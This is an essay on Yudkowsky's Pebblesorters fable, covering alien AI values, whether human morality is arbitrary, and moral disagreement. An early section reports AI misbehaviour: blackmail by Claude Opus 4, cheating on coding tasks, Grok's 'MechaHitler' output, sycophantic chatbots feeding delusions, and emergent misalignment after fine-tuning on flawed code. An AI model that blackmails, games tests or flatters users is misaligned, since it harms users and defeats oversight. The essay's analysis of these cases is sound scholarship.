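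Heylighen may well be right about what a language model is likely to suggest. But his argument shows only that an intelligent mind needs some values to guide its attention, not that it needs ours. A machine that wanted heaps of 91 could learn from experience that landslides matter and sunspots mostly don't, without listing every obstacle in the universe, and the values guiding its attention would all be about pebbles. Heylighen also says that forcing a single goal on a model would make it less flexible and less intelligent. That would give companies a reason not to do it, but they might still end up with a flexible machine that has several odd goals.

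Heylighen's other main point is that developers and users select AI for being useful, not for its ability to survive and compete. He thinks this makes it submissive, even slavish, instead of hungry for power. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he worries about chatbots that encourage unstable people in their delusions. But he sees the flattery as the opposite of a wish to dominate, while they see it as an early sign that an AI has learned to want something its makers didn't intend. Both views could be right, because an AI can be eager to please and still have learned the wrong purpose for pleasing people.

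### Human faults

Existing AI systems also provide evidence about how alien AI values are. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect such behavior if AIs have alien drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with helpfulness.

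Barnett and colleagues reply that nothing on the list is alien. People blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was a person. They also complain that the book explains away good behavior by saying that many different goals could produce it. If a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office, the motive could be generosity or a plan to poison everyone. There may be more possible bad motives than good ones, but that alone is no reason to suspect the colleague.

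The cookie example is a good reply to the counting argument, but the colleague is human, and people have long experience of how colleagues who bring cookies turn out. Nobody has such experience with superintelligences. On the other hand, the list of misdeeds gives little support to the idea that trained AIs are like creatures who want 41 stones in every nest. One would expect these faults from a system trained on a great deal of human writing that had learned some of the worst of it.

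Betley and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained language models on one narrow bad habit, writing flawed code. The models then also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways unrelated to code. One kind of bad behavior seems to go together with other kinds in these models, much as it does in human stories about villains.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as mildly good news. If one bad habit brings others with it, training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in several. But they doubt that a model's learned idea of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. That idea might give too much weight to agreeing with everyone, for instance. They also doubt that anyone knows how to make a model's conduct depend on that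 idea alone.

The experiment also raises a problem for Heylighen. If models absorb values and knowledge together, we wouldn't expect a little extra training to turn a helpful assistant into a professed Nazi. The model must have already known about Nazis, and the extra training changed what it did with that knowledge. Its new values were horrible but recognizably human, so the result doesn't support the forecast of utterly alien values either.

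Even human-like values might not be good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares, who mention the forty-one stones in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also imagine there a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't think this is likely, since anyone who could get everything else right could probably fix that too. They worry more about an AI that cares about people a little, but in the wrong way. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or it might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

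This partly repeats the counting argument, since the authors list many more ways to go wrong than to go right and say the examples aren't predictions. It also makes the task look harder than it has to be. The authors concede that engineers wouldn't need to write down every human value if they could build a machine that reliably tried to do what people meant, but think present methods fall far short of that.

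One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay called the dispute about alien preferences a red herring. People want different things, often selfish ones, so a human who became superintelligent might be a disaster for everyone else. Biko valued correct heaps, as the other Pebblesorters did, but he was wrong about 91. If he had been superintelligent, the Pebblesorters might never have had the few centuries they needed to change their minds.

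## Does the story imply that human morality is arbitrary?

To most readers, a life spent sorting pebbles looks pointless. A Pebblesorter would think the same of human lives, because people go to concerts, nurse sick strangers and argue about prisons but never build a heap. A reader could conclude that neither species has any justification for its values, and that each just cares about whatever it happens to care about. Yvain drew part of this conclusion when he called humanity's choice of moral system arbitrary.

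Yudkowsky rejects the idea that human morality is arbitrary. In an essay published four days after the fable, he wrote, "I really truly do believe that humanity is better than the Pebblesorters", and added that he was not being sarcastic.

### What makes something arbitrary?

Yudkowsky had begun two days earlier by asking what people mean by "arbitrary". He proposed that a thought feels arbitrary when we expect it to come with a justification and can't find one. If someone says that the probability of finding life on Mars is 6.203 × 10<sup>-23</sup>, the number sounds arbitrary because such a precise figure should come from a calculation, and the speaker hasn't given one. "Less than 1 percent" doesn't sound arbitrary, since it is easy to imagine what might support it.

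He explained justification in a similar way. Roughly, a mind treats X as a justification for Y if accepting X leads it to accept Y, or to hold Y more strongly. Minds built differently will therefore find different things arbitrary. Splitting a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 seems arbitrary to a human, who expects a reason for it and can't think of one. A Pebblesorter would consider the split justified because 19 is correct and 38 isn't.

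Yudkowsky invented a character called Sinned to challenge the idea that a claim is arbitrary if any mind rejects it. Sinned insists that morality isn't arbitrary, whatever anyone says to her. If one dissenting mind were enough to make a claim arbitrary, her dissent would make the claim "morality is arbitrary" arbitrary too.

In another version of Yudkowsky's pie story, her opposite, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have the whole pie. Yudkowsky thinks an equal share is fair, whether or not Dennis ever agrees. If "fair" meant only "what everyone can be persuaded to call fair", people would have nothing to persuade each other of.

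He thinks "right" works the same way. It names a fixed standard, concerned with things like sentient beings staying alive, people being happy and controlling their own lives, and minds exploring new territory instead of repeating themselves. He doesn't claim the list is complete, and usually ends it with "etc." For the Pebblesorters' standard he coined the word "p-right", which in practice depends on whether a heap contains a prime number of pebbles. A well-informed Pebblesorter could agree that nursing a stranger is right, and a human can agree that it is p-pointless unless the stranger will recover and sort pebbles. Humans can also agree that the Pebblesorters are p-better than humans. This leaves open whether the two sides still disagree about anything.

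Human morality is therefore p-arbitrary, and Yudkowsky's response is "who cares?" By the human standard, it has plenty of justifications. He gives some when he explains why people shouldn't adopt natural selection's goal of spreading genes, even though natural selection made them. He points out that old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out, and that a dying gazelle goes on feeling pain that can no longer help it survive. These are moral complaints, and he doesn't pretend they are anything more, but they are still justifications.

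### Why not "h-right"?

Several readers thought it would be more honest to speak of "p-right" and "h-right", with the h standing for "human". Yudkowsky refused in *No License To Be Human*, published on 20 August 2008. He objected that "h-right" suggests an act is right because of something to do with being human, whereas he would call it right because it saves lives or makes people happy.

A later commenter on his essays illustrated the difference with a boulder rolling toward a toddler. A rescuer helps the toddler because the child will otherwise die, not because helping the toddler rather than the boulder is the human choice. Being human may explain why the rescuer cares about that, but it isn't part of the reason for acting.

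The label would also make morality depend on whatever people happen to be like. One reader pointed out that slavery was once very human. Another, Ben Jones, imagined a pill that makes people sincerely believe that murder is right. If "right" meant "what humans approve of", murder would become right once enough people took the pill. On Yudkowsky's view, murder would still be wrong even if everyone on Earth had taken it, just as 91 would not become prime if everyone believed it was.

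He also doesn't think values become right by fitting together well. If five people survey a city, their maps will roughly agree, but if one person draws an imaginary map in a living room with the blinds closed and copies it four times, the five maps will agree perfectly and be useless. Similarly, Pebblesorters who finally learned about primes might recognize the rule with great relief and find that all their values now formed a consistent whole, but they would still only be making prime heaps.

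By this time Yudkowsky also admitted that the label "p-right" might have added to the confusion, because it suggests that the Pebblesorters have their own kind of rightness rather than an interest in prime numbers. They are trying to build prime heaps, not "p-prime" heaps, meaning heaps of the sort that Pebblesorters build, and humans have no separate "h-prime" either.

Roko, one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics, compared him to a man who insists that he is drinking water and not H<sub>2</sub>O. If "right" refers to what humans would want if they were fully consistent, then "h-right" is a good name for it.

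The comparison overlooks a distinction that another reader, Richard, raised in the same discussion, between what a word refers to and how it came to refer to it. For a long time, a metal bar kept near Paris determined which length the word "meter" named, but filing a piece off the bar would not have made Mont Blanc taller. Human minds could likewise determine which standard the word "right" names without being what makes an act right.

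But this defense is open to an objection, because another bar would have served just as well. Richard suspected that the standard was chosen in a relative way, since the choice seemed to depend on whatever Yudkowsky himself valued, after some unspecified idealization. Primes don't raise this difficulty because they can be defined in one line, but a list of values that ends in "etc." needs something to determine how it continues, and the obvious candidate is the human mind.

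### The same essay by a Pebblesorter

Roko was also worried that Yudkowsky's case was "entirely symmetric". If you replace the human terms with the Pebblesorter ones, every step still works. A Pebblesorter philosopher could write that sorting pebbles is not at all p-arbitrary, since it has the best p-justification there is. She could admit that humans are better than Pebblesorters and ask why anyone should care about being "better" instead of p-better. She could say that she chooses prime heaps because they are p-right, not because they are her people's custom, and indignantly deny being a p-relativist.

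Another reader rewrote one of Yudkowsky's sentences, swapping humans and Pebblesorters. Yudkowsky had written that humans happen to be the sort of beings who do good, but that this is "a mere happenstance of a moral miracle" and not the justification for having fun instead of sorting pebbles. In the reader's version, Pebblesorters happen to be the sort of beings who do p-good, but this is a mere happenstance of a p-moral miracle and not the p-justification for sorting pebbles instead of having fun.

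Roko thought this symmetry was enough to make the view a form of moral relativism. A commenter called komponisto objected instead that morality is supposed to provide "a way of arbitrating between beings, or groups, with different interests". Without that, humans pursue human interests, Pebblesorters pursue theirs, and whoever has the bigger guns or builds AI first wins. komponisto thought we really are in this situation and only wanted Yudkowsky to be honest about it.

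The most elaborate version of the objection is the sequel about the Great Book, posted in the comments under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. Its young researcher reasons much as Yudkowsky does. A Heap Relativist asks why the Pebblesorters should privilege what they happen to want. The researcher answers that this is the wrong question because it presupposes "some kind of magical Sorter in the sky", and that even if such a Sorter existed, Pebblesorters would have no reason to accept its heaps unless they themselves judged those heaps right. The Relativist then imagines an alien race called humans, who would be as happy with nine pebbles as with seven. The researcher replies, "True, but so what? They aren't right." The researcher then builds the machine that turns the whole species into heaps.

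The parody is slightly unfair, because the researcher says that "right" simply means the computation "we use", which is close to the label Yudkowsky rejected, "h-right". On Yudkowsky's view, the researcher should say that "correct" means prime, whoever does the computing. But this correction makes the symmetry more exact, so it doesn't help Yudkowsky much.

The ending is also less of an objection than it seems. It horrifies human readers, but Yudkowsky expected that Pebblesorters would gladly give their lives for an AI that sorted the galaxy for them. The researcher's reasoning is about as good as its human counterpart, and it leads to a massacre because it starts from heaps. That agrees with what Yudkowsky says about maps drawn in the living room. It also means humans can't take much comfort from the quality of their own reasoning, since where that reasoning leads depends on where it started.

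### Similar arguments, different standards

A reader called Nominull gave the defense that Yudkowsky liked best, and Yudkowsky replied, "I'm glad someone gets it, anyway." Yudkowsky admits that a pebble sorter might care about primes instead of morality. Nominull argued that calling him a moral relativist for this is like calling him a "primality relativist" for admitting that a human might care about morality instead of primes. Human indifference to primes doesn't make primality arbitrary.

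Two essays can match line for line without the standards they defend being equally good. Calling the standards equally good requires some test to compare them by. A standard that takes suffering into account is better than one that ignores it if the test is rightness, but worse if the test is primality. Anyone who calls them equal is using a third test, and should say what it is and why either side should accept it.

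The matching essays also obscure a difference in content between human morality and the Pebblesorters' values. komponisto assumed that, under human morality, humans should look after themselves, but one reader doubted that people who met the Pebblesorters in space would think it right to destroy or reprogram them. The Pebblesorters might well think it p-right to reprogram the humans. Human morality can value a Pebblesorter's life for its own sake, whereas Pebblesorters value a human life only to the extent that it helps with sorting pebbles. Humans could therefore use their morality to arbitrate between the two species, although the Pebblesorters would have no interest in the results.

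Roko proposed a third test, which was to adopt as a final goal the pursuit of things that are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom later argued that resources and self-preservation are useful in this way. Roko's test would break the symmetry, because heaps of pebbles are not useful for everything. Another reader doubted that any value would pass the test for every possible agent. Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that he saw no reason why being useful for every goal should make something worth wanting for its own sake. Money, for example, is useful to nearly everyone, but banknotes would not be worth having on a planet where nobody could spend them.

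A critic in a 2012 discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, wanted to know what was "o-right", meaning objectively right. Knowing that torture is h-wrong and that scattering a correct heap is p-wrong doesn't tell anyone which is objectively worse. But the critic feared that the objective answer might be very different from the human one, and preferred to stay h-right and never find out. Someone who would reject objective morality if it approved of torture already puts concern for people above it. That makes it less clear what the critic hoped to gain from knowing what is o-right, though it doesn't show that nothing is.

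Yvain used two baseball umpires to explain what he still found missing. The first decides every close call in favor of the New York Yankees. The second always follows Rulebook X, but he wrote it himself, and its rule is to do whatever benefits the Yankees. His calls are correct by the book but no fairer than the first umpire's. Yudkowsky's standard doesn't mention humans, but Yvain thought that only a human would have picked it out of all the possible standards.

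Yudkowsky had compared morality with induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. He imagined "Anti-Inductors", who think a coin less likely to land heads each time it lands heads. If someone points out that their method has always failed, they can answer that it is therefore bound to work next time. They are wrong, even though nothing will persuade them of it.

Yvain accepted this but saw a difference. People keep induction because they suspect it matches how the world works, but he could find nothing outside human opinion for human values to match. Another reader suggested putting inductors and Anti-Inductors in a hostile environment to see who lasted longer. The same contest between humans and Pebblesorters would show whose values were better for survival, but neither side thinks survival makes its values right. Yudkowsky himself had said the two cases were "not exactly"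 analogous, and this seems to be the weakest part of his comparison.

The argument resumed in 2010, when Roko wrote *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. Roko noted that Yudkowsky's theory gives no reason to expect aliens to discover the same standard, and that aliens with a different standard won't change it just because humans call their own "true goodness". In practice, the theory is therefore equivalent to denying moral realism. Roko thought that people who accept this and still call themselves realists only want to give their morals a "Grand Badge Of Authority".

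In the replies, a critic accepted that "right" names a fixed standard that wouldn't change if humans did, but asked why Yudkowsky had singled out this standard from countless others. The critic suspected that he had looked at human brains and liked what he saw. Yudkowsky answered that human brains explain why people care about the standard but aren't their justification for following it. Asked why humans should act on their own preferences rather than those of the Babyeaters, aliens from another of his stories who eat their young, he said that children should live and be happy and have fun, and pointed out that this answer doesn't mention humans.

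Yudkowsky is right about the reasons people give, and those reasons are enough to answer the charge that human morality is unsupported. But they don't meet his critics' demand for a reason to favor the human standard that doesn't already rely on that standard. Yudkowsky thinks no such reason could exist, because a reason can persuade only a mind disposed to respond to it. Many of his critics agree, but they think this is exactly what people mean by calling morality relative. One wrote that Yudkowsky just says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have".

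### Accidents of history

The question is confusing partly because "arbitrary" can mean that something has no justification, that it has no cause, or that it would have been different if history had gone differently. Something can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not in another. A winning raffle number has a cause, since somebody drew that ticket, but nothing justifies that number over another. The French drive on the right because of historical accidents, yet a driver in Paris has an excellent justification for doing so.

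| Meaning of "arbitrary" | Caring about correct heaps | Caring about lives and happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Without a justification | Yes by the human standard, no by the Pebblesorters' | No by the human standard, yes by the Pebblesorters' |
| Without a cause | No, though nobody remembers the cause | No, since evolution and upbringing explain much of it |
| Dependent on accidents of history | Almost certainly | Probably, at least in part |

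Value contingency is the idea that our basic values would have been different if our evolution or history had gone differently. The fable suggests this idea when the narrator guesses that the passion for heaps came from runaway sexual selection, "started by sheer accident a million years ago". If that accident had been slightly different, the Pebblesorters might have fought their wars over square numbers.

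Charles Darwin imagined something similar for humans in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became intelligent enough, though not necessarily one like ours. If people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution of the population question". Most Pebblesorters similarly believe that smarter minds make smarter heaps. Darwin was unconvinced and pointed out in a later edition that many human societies had practiced infanticide.

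Darwin's bees kill for the good of the hive, while the Pebblesorters' heaps are no use to anyone. Human kindness seems more like the bees' sense of duty in this respect, because creatures that help one another often do better. Yudkowsky thinks that compassion may be fairly common among evolved species for this reason, and that laughter is probably much rarer. If so, some human values are less accidental than others, but that wouldn't make them better justified. Cruelty would still be wrong even if evolution usually produced cruel species.

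A belief can also depend on an accident and still be true. Someone might learn that 91 is 7 times 13 only through a chance remark, but the multiplication is still correct. Similarly, if the Pebblesorters found proof that their passion began with a mating display, they would learn nothing new about which heaps are prime.

The philosopher Sharon Street showed where origins do cause trouble, in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Her target is the view that some things are valuable independently of what anyone values. She argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, for example by making nearly everyone think that they have special duties to their own children. A realist has to say how this influence is related to the independent truths about value, and she thinks that both possible answers are bad:

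- If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our judgments around without regard to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. Arriving would be a remarkable coincidence.
- If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect these truths. Street thinks that science has a better explanation. Ancestors who felt that they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was true.

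She concludes that this kind of realism is mistaken and that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

Her dilemma is a serious problem for most Pebblesorters, if they believe that correct heaps would be worth building even if nobody had ever wanted one. Runaway sexual selection would then have had to settle, by accident, on the one activity that gives life its meaning. A Pebblesorter who used "correct" to mean only "prime" would have no such coincidence to explain, because her word would just name what her ancestors came to care about.

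Yudkowsky can avoid this problem in the same way. One reader told him that if eating babies would have been wrong even in a world where humans had evolved to do it, then it took "a stupendous amount of luck" for humans to evolve to care about what is right. Another reader answered that people in that world would use the word "right" for eating babies and would need another word for saving them. If people gave the name "right" to something they already cared about, it is unsurprising that they care about what is right. This is presumably what Yudkowsky meant when he called human goodness a moral miracle but not a causal one.

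The escape has a drawback, because the Pebblesorters can use the same reasoning to congratulate themselves on a p-moral miracle. It also means that Yudkowsky and Street disagree about Darwin's bees. On Street's view, if the sisters valued killing their brothers above everything else, and still valued it that highly after thinking it through, they might have good reason to kill them. On Yudkowsky's view, the killing would be wrong for the sisters too, although they wouldn't care.

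## Do the Pebblesorters disagree with us about what is right?

Suppose a human visitor and a Pebblesorter are standing beside a flooding river. The water is about to carry off a human child and a heap of 103 pebbles, and the Pebblesorter has time to save only one. She saves the heap. When the visitor asks how she could do that, she answers that it was the correct thing to do.

Whether the two of them disagree depends on how we translate "correct". If the word means "prime", she has said roughly that her choice preserved a prime heap, and the visitor can't deny that. They agree about everything that happened but want different things. If the word means "right", she has said that it was right to let the child drown. The visitor thinks it was terribly wrong, so at least one of them is mistaken.

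The same thing happens on a small scale between speakers of English. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, notes that a Briton can point at some food and say "that is chips" while an American says "that is not chips", and both can be telling the truth. Yudkowsky's narrator never has to choose a translation, because English speakers use "correct" for sums as well as for conduct. The Great War of 1957 is a real disagreement under any translation, since both armies mean the same thing by the word, and the difficulty arises only between Pebblesorters and outsiders.

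### "Correct" as "prime"

Yudkowsky would translate the word as "prime". He gives his reasons in "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement", which he published on the same day as the fable. The wiki summary of the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* is a single question, "How can you make errors about morality?"

Yudkowsky was answering an objection to his view of morality from the philosopher Richard Chappell. If Bob uses "wrong" to mean "forbidden by Bob's morality", and Sally uses it to mean "forbidden by Sally's morality", then Bob's claim that abortion is wrong and Sally's claim that it isn't could both be true. They would have nothing to argue about.

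Yudkowsky replied that people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it. He thought Bob and Sally probably met both conditions. He compared Bob's morality to a short computer program whose output nobody can guess by looking at the code, rather than a list with "abortion is wrong" written on it. His example is a simple machine with six states and two symbols that prints more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops.

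Bob can therefore be wrong about what his own values imply. He may be mistaken about what a fetus can sense, or he may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing as a bad influence without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the arguments. If Sally's values come from much the same program, they can point out such mistakes to each other.

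This describes the Pebblesorters' own quarrels over 91 and 1957 well. A human who knows about primes could join these arguments and would usually win.

The choice at the river is different, because the visitor has no mistake to correct. Yudkowsky says that a machine that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes pencils do different things without disagreeing about anything. But he warns readers not to think of other people this way. Even a psychopath has something to discuss with everyone else if, knowing all the facts, he would take a pill that made him care about others. A Pebblesorter would take that pill only if she thought it would lead to more correct heaps.

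Yudkowsky returned to the pebbles in 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser, another Less Wrong writer, suggested that nothing has value in itself. Yudkowsky asked whether a heap of five pebbles is prime in itself, or only because something outside the heap labels it "PRIME" and could label other heaps the same way. Nobody can stop the heap from being prime without changing the number of pebbles. He said that the awfulness of a murder is "exactly as intrinsic", even though the Pebblesorters neither work it out nor care about it.

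So if "correct" means "prime", the lack of disagreement doesn't make morality a matter of opinion. Timothy Williamson defends a similar point in *Good as Usual* (2025), which *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses. He is replying to Sharon Street, who argued that another community's word "good" could have named a different property, and that nothing independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose word was better. Williamson asks how a lack of disagreement would show that the two groups aren't both stating truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. "103 is prime" and "it was wrong to let the child drown" could both be such truths. His reply is fair, but Street could still ask which of the two truths should have guided the rescue.

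### "Correct" as "right"

A translator who had never heard of prime numbers would probably begin with how the Pebblesorters use the word. They use it to praise one another, go to war over it, and arrange their lives around it, as humans do with words like "right" and "good".

The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued for translating by use in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that their general word of praise is the same as his, "good". He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while they apply it to people who are "bold and burly" and collect more scalps than average. The islanders understand that he is praising people, and are surprised only by the people he picks. If the word meant whatever each side applied it to, "good" would mean something like "doing no murder" to him and "productive of maximum scalps" to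 them, and they would not be disagreeing. Hare thought they obviously were, and concluded that the word means the same on both sides and that its meaning lies in the attitude it expresses.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) begin *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* with this case but disown its stereotypes of native peoples. In a less offensive version, the missionary lands among the Pebblesorters and calls a devoted nurse "correct". They would see that he was praising her but wonder why, since she had never built a heap.

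Forty years after Hare, Horgan and Timmons (1992) used a similar story in *Troubles on moral twin earth* to argue against naturalists, who hold that moral properties are part of the natural world. Some naturalists think "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates how people use the word. Chappell explains the argument in a blog post, *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). Suppose people on Earth praise and blame according to how much happiness an act produces, so "right" refers to producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, a very similar planet, people praise and blame according to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells them to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. On this view, an Earthling who says a kind lie is right and a Twin who says it isn't would both be telling the truth in their own languages, even though they seem to be arguing about whether to tell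 the lie.

Chappell contrasts this with water. If the clear liquid on another planet is a different chemical, and people there say "water is not H<sub>2</sub>O", hardly anyone thinks they are contradicting us, because they are talking about something else. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't get their meaning the way "water" does.

The naturalist theory they attack implies that "correct" means "prime", because whether a heap is prime regulates how the Pebblesorters use the word. If that theory gives the wrong translation of the Twins' words, it may also give the wrong translation of the Pebblesorters'.

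Still, the feeling that there must be a disagreement is weaker with the Pebblesorters. The Earthling and the Twin are both thinking about the lie and the person who will hear it, but the Pebblesorter at the river barely thinks about the child. David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that Horgan and Timmons leave out too much detail, and that their example loses its force once that detail is added. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends the naturalist Richard Boyd by arguing that his theory ties what a word refers to with what its users can come to know. On that theory, either the Twins' word refers to the same property as ours, or the two planets differ more than the example suggests. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, discusses naturalists who accept that Earthlings and Twins don't disagree. It is much easier to accept that the Pebblesorters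 don't disagree with us.

But the visitor and the Pebblesorter seem to be at odds about something, since they can't both get what they want at the river. Merli suggests that moral words might describe natural facts, while the last "ought" before a person acts expresses a commitment to act. If so, the Pebblesorter could mean "prime" by "correct" and still clash with the visitor when each decides what to do. Yudkowsky could reply that a machine that makes paperclips and one that makes pencils clash over metal and wood in the same way, and that a clash alone doesn't amount to a disagreement.

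Plunkett and Sundell offer another possibility. They reject Hare's inference that people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words, because people often disagree about how to use a word. Suppose one housemate says the kitchen is clean and another says it isn't, though both see the same crumbs. They may have different standards in mind, but the disagreement is real because its outcome determines which standard the house will follow and who has to clean. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, and they think many moral arguments work this way, often without the speakers realizing it.

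If humans and Pebblesorters shared a planet, they could argue like this about what the laws should call "right", even if each side meant something different by the word. They would have less common ground than the housemates, who both want to avoid food poisoning. The Pebblesorters might agree to protect human children in return for gravel, but such a bargain wouldn't mean that anyone had changed their mind.

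### Chappell's reading

In 2011 Muehlhauser, who worked on metaethics, asked Less Wrong for help because he still couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's position was. Chappell replied with a summary, and Muehlhauser said it made sense of the position for him. On Chappell's reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as people's lives and happiness. It has this meaning because the speaker values X, Y and Z, or would value them after some kind of idealization. The speaker's values determine which goods the word refers to, as the metal bar determined which length "meter" referred to, but they are not part of the word's meaning.

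This explains why murder would still be wrong if Chappell came to enjoy it. He judges the imagined case in his present language. A murderous version of him who said "Murder is right!" would be telling the truth in a slightly different language, and the two would be talking past each other.

It also explains why "right" and "prime" are both tempting translations of the Pebblesorters' "correct". The word gets its meaning from what its speakers value, as "right" does, but it names prime heaps.

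Chappell thought this was an improvement on saying that "right" means "what I want", but he raised three objections:

- It rules out real disagreement about basic values. Chappell thinks people with different basic values can still share the idea of a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favor of an act or desire whether or not it moves the agent. They can then disagree about which things give us such reasons.
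- It makes people infallible in a way that seems implausible. Anyone who understands how "right" gets its meaning can know, without checking anything, that their own fundamental values are right.
- It gives preferences a job that they shouldn't have. If morality is objective, what people want shouldn't settle even what the word "right" refers to.

Some readers answered the first two objections by arguing that people don't know exactly what their own values are. People can therefore be wrong about their values, and two people who seem to disagree about basic values may just be unsure what their shared values imply. One reader added that Chappell had left out the idea of morality as a computation. Nobody can see all the consequences of a complicated computation, so people can easily make mistakes about morality and argue over it.

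Chappell replied that this allows only superficial mistakes. He objected that, on Yudkowsky's view, people would know their fundamental values were right, whatever those values turned out to be, even if they didn't know exactly which things are right. He also imagined two people, Bob and Jane, who would still disagree about abortion however much they learned. Yudkowsky's view implies that they must be talking about different things, while Chappell thinks they could still be disagreeing about abortion.

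A Pebblesorter can be wrong about whether a heap of 91 pebbles is correct, and for a long time she can be wrong about what all correct heaps have in common. Suppose she then learns about primes and asks, "But are prime heaps really worth building?" If "worth building" just means "prime", she has asked whether prime heaps are prime, but it sounds like a much better question than that. Humans can ask a similar question about happiness, and Chappell thinks people can sensibly doubt whether even their most carefully considered values are on the right track.

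One reader replied to the third objection that Chappell was asking for the impossible, because information about morality exists only in complicated minds like ours and nobody could extract the same information from a pebble sorter's mind. Chappell advised people who doubt that objective morality exists to become error theorists, who hold that moral claims are meant to state objective facts but that there are no such facts. He preferred this to changing what the word "morality" means. Another reader worried that if a typical person's values turned out to be incoherent even after idealization, Yudkowsky's "right" wouldn't refer to anything, though the word should presumably still mean something.

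A naturalist could avoid this problem if all possible minds, after enough idealization, would value the same things. Chappell explains in his post on Moral Twin Earth why this probably won't work. If idealizing means only giving people more information and making their views consistent, minds that start with different values will end up with different views. Ideal Pebblesorters would make no more mistakes about which heaps are correct, but they would still build heaps. If idealizing also means making people care about the right things, the naturalist first has to say what those are, which is the question idealization was supposed to answer.

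### Is sorting pebbles a morality at all?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, would not translate the Pebblesorters' word as "right", and their reason doesn't depend on what the word refers to. They claim that the concept of morality itself guarantees some moral truths. For example, it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation or to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and there is some reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy. (Most of these come with the qualification that something else might outweigh them.) In their view, a set of rules that doesn't include a wide enough range of these "moral fixed points" is not a morality, and someone who rejects many of them isn't thinking about morality.

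Evers and Streumer, in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, compare the claim to one about the concept of a bachelor. Anyone who talks about married bachelors has misunderstood the word, and on this view anyone who denies that recreational slaughter is wrong similarly lacks the concept "wrong" or grasps it poorly. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that the moral truths are less trivial than the truth that bachelors are unmarried, but say that denying them seems almost as crazy.

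As far as anyone can tell from the story, the Pebblesorters' code has no fixed points. It therefore doesn't compete with human morality, any more than good taste does, and their word "correct" doesn't mean "morally right". Earlier tests would have counted the code as a morality. Hare asked only that people apply a principle to everyone and treat it as overriding, and the Pebblesorters do both. Swinburne (2024) considers similar definitions in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’* but prefers one that also requires almost all of certain fixed points, which would exclude the Pebblesorters' code.

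The fixed points apply only to "beings like us", who are mortal, feel pain, can make friends and have some empathy, among other things. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether Pebblesorters have friends. If they are enough like us, the one at the river was wrong to ignore the child, whether or not she has a word for "wrong". But she might accept that people should help when helping is very easy and still deny that it was very easy here, because the loss of a heap of 103 was enormous to her.

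Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also consider the question of why we should follow morality instead of "schmorality", a system that leaves out some of the fixed points. They call it "an excellent question" but decline to answer it, adding that every kind of moral realist faces it. A Pebblesorter could accept everything they say about the concept of morality, agree that she has no morality, and keep sorting pebbles.

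### Which "ought" to use

The Pebblesorters' expression "good reason" also needs translating. Their philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat or mate is to sort pebbles. "Prime" may be a fine translation of "correct" when they talk about heaps, but "good reason" can't mean "prime" here, because they use it to say what to do.

Eklund's puzzle is about words like this. He focuses on the "ought" that settles what to do and sets aside moral words, since people can know what they morally ought to do and still wonder whether they really ought to do it. He imagines a community whose "ought" guides action just as ours does but applies to different acts, and he writes their word as "ought*".

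In his example, these people are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to do it, and they agree, but add that they ought* to. When we insist that what they ought* to do isn't what they really ought to do, they agree again, and point out that what we ought to do isn't what we really ought* to do. Everything they say is true, but we may feel, as the child dies, that they have missed something.

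It is hard to say what they have missed. If we ask which word people ought to live by, we are using our own "ought", so the answer favors us, just as their version of the question favors them. Eklund thinks that either there is a further question about which word to follow, which apparently nobody can put into words, or there is no further question. In the second case, he sees no basis for thinking that what we ought to do is objectively more important than what we ought* to do. He calls it "complacent" to accept this and still attach as much importance to "ought" as before.

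By that standard, Yudkowsky's "who cares?" about being p-arbitrary is complacent. He could fairly answer that the child's life matters just as much after the puzzle is raised as it did before. But a Pebblesorter can say the same about her heap. Eklund's point is that if there is no further question, nothing favors either answer except the word each of them happens to use.

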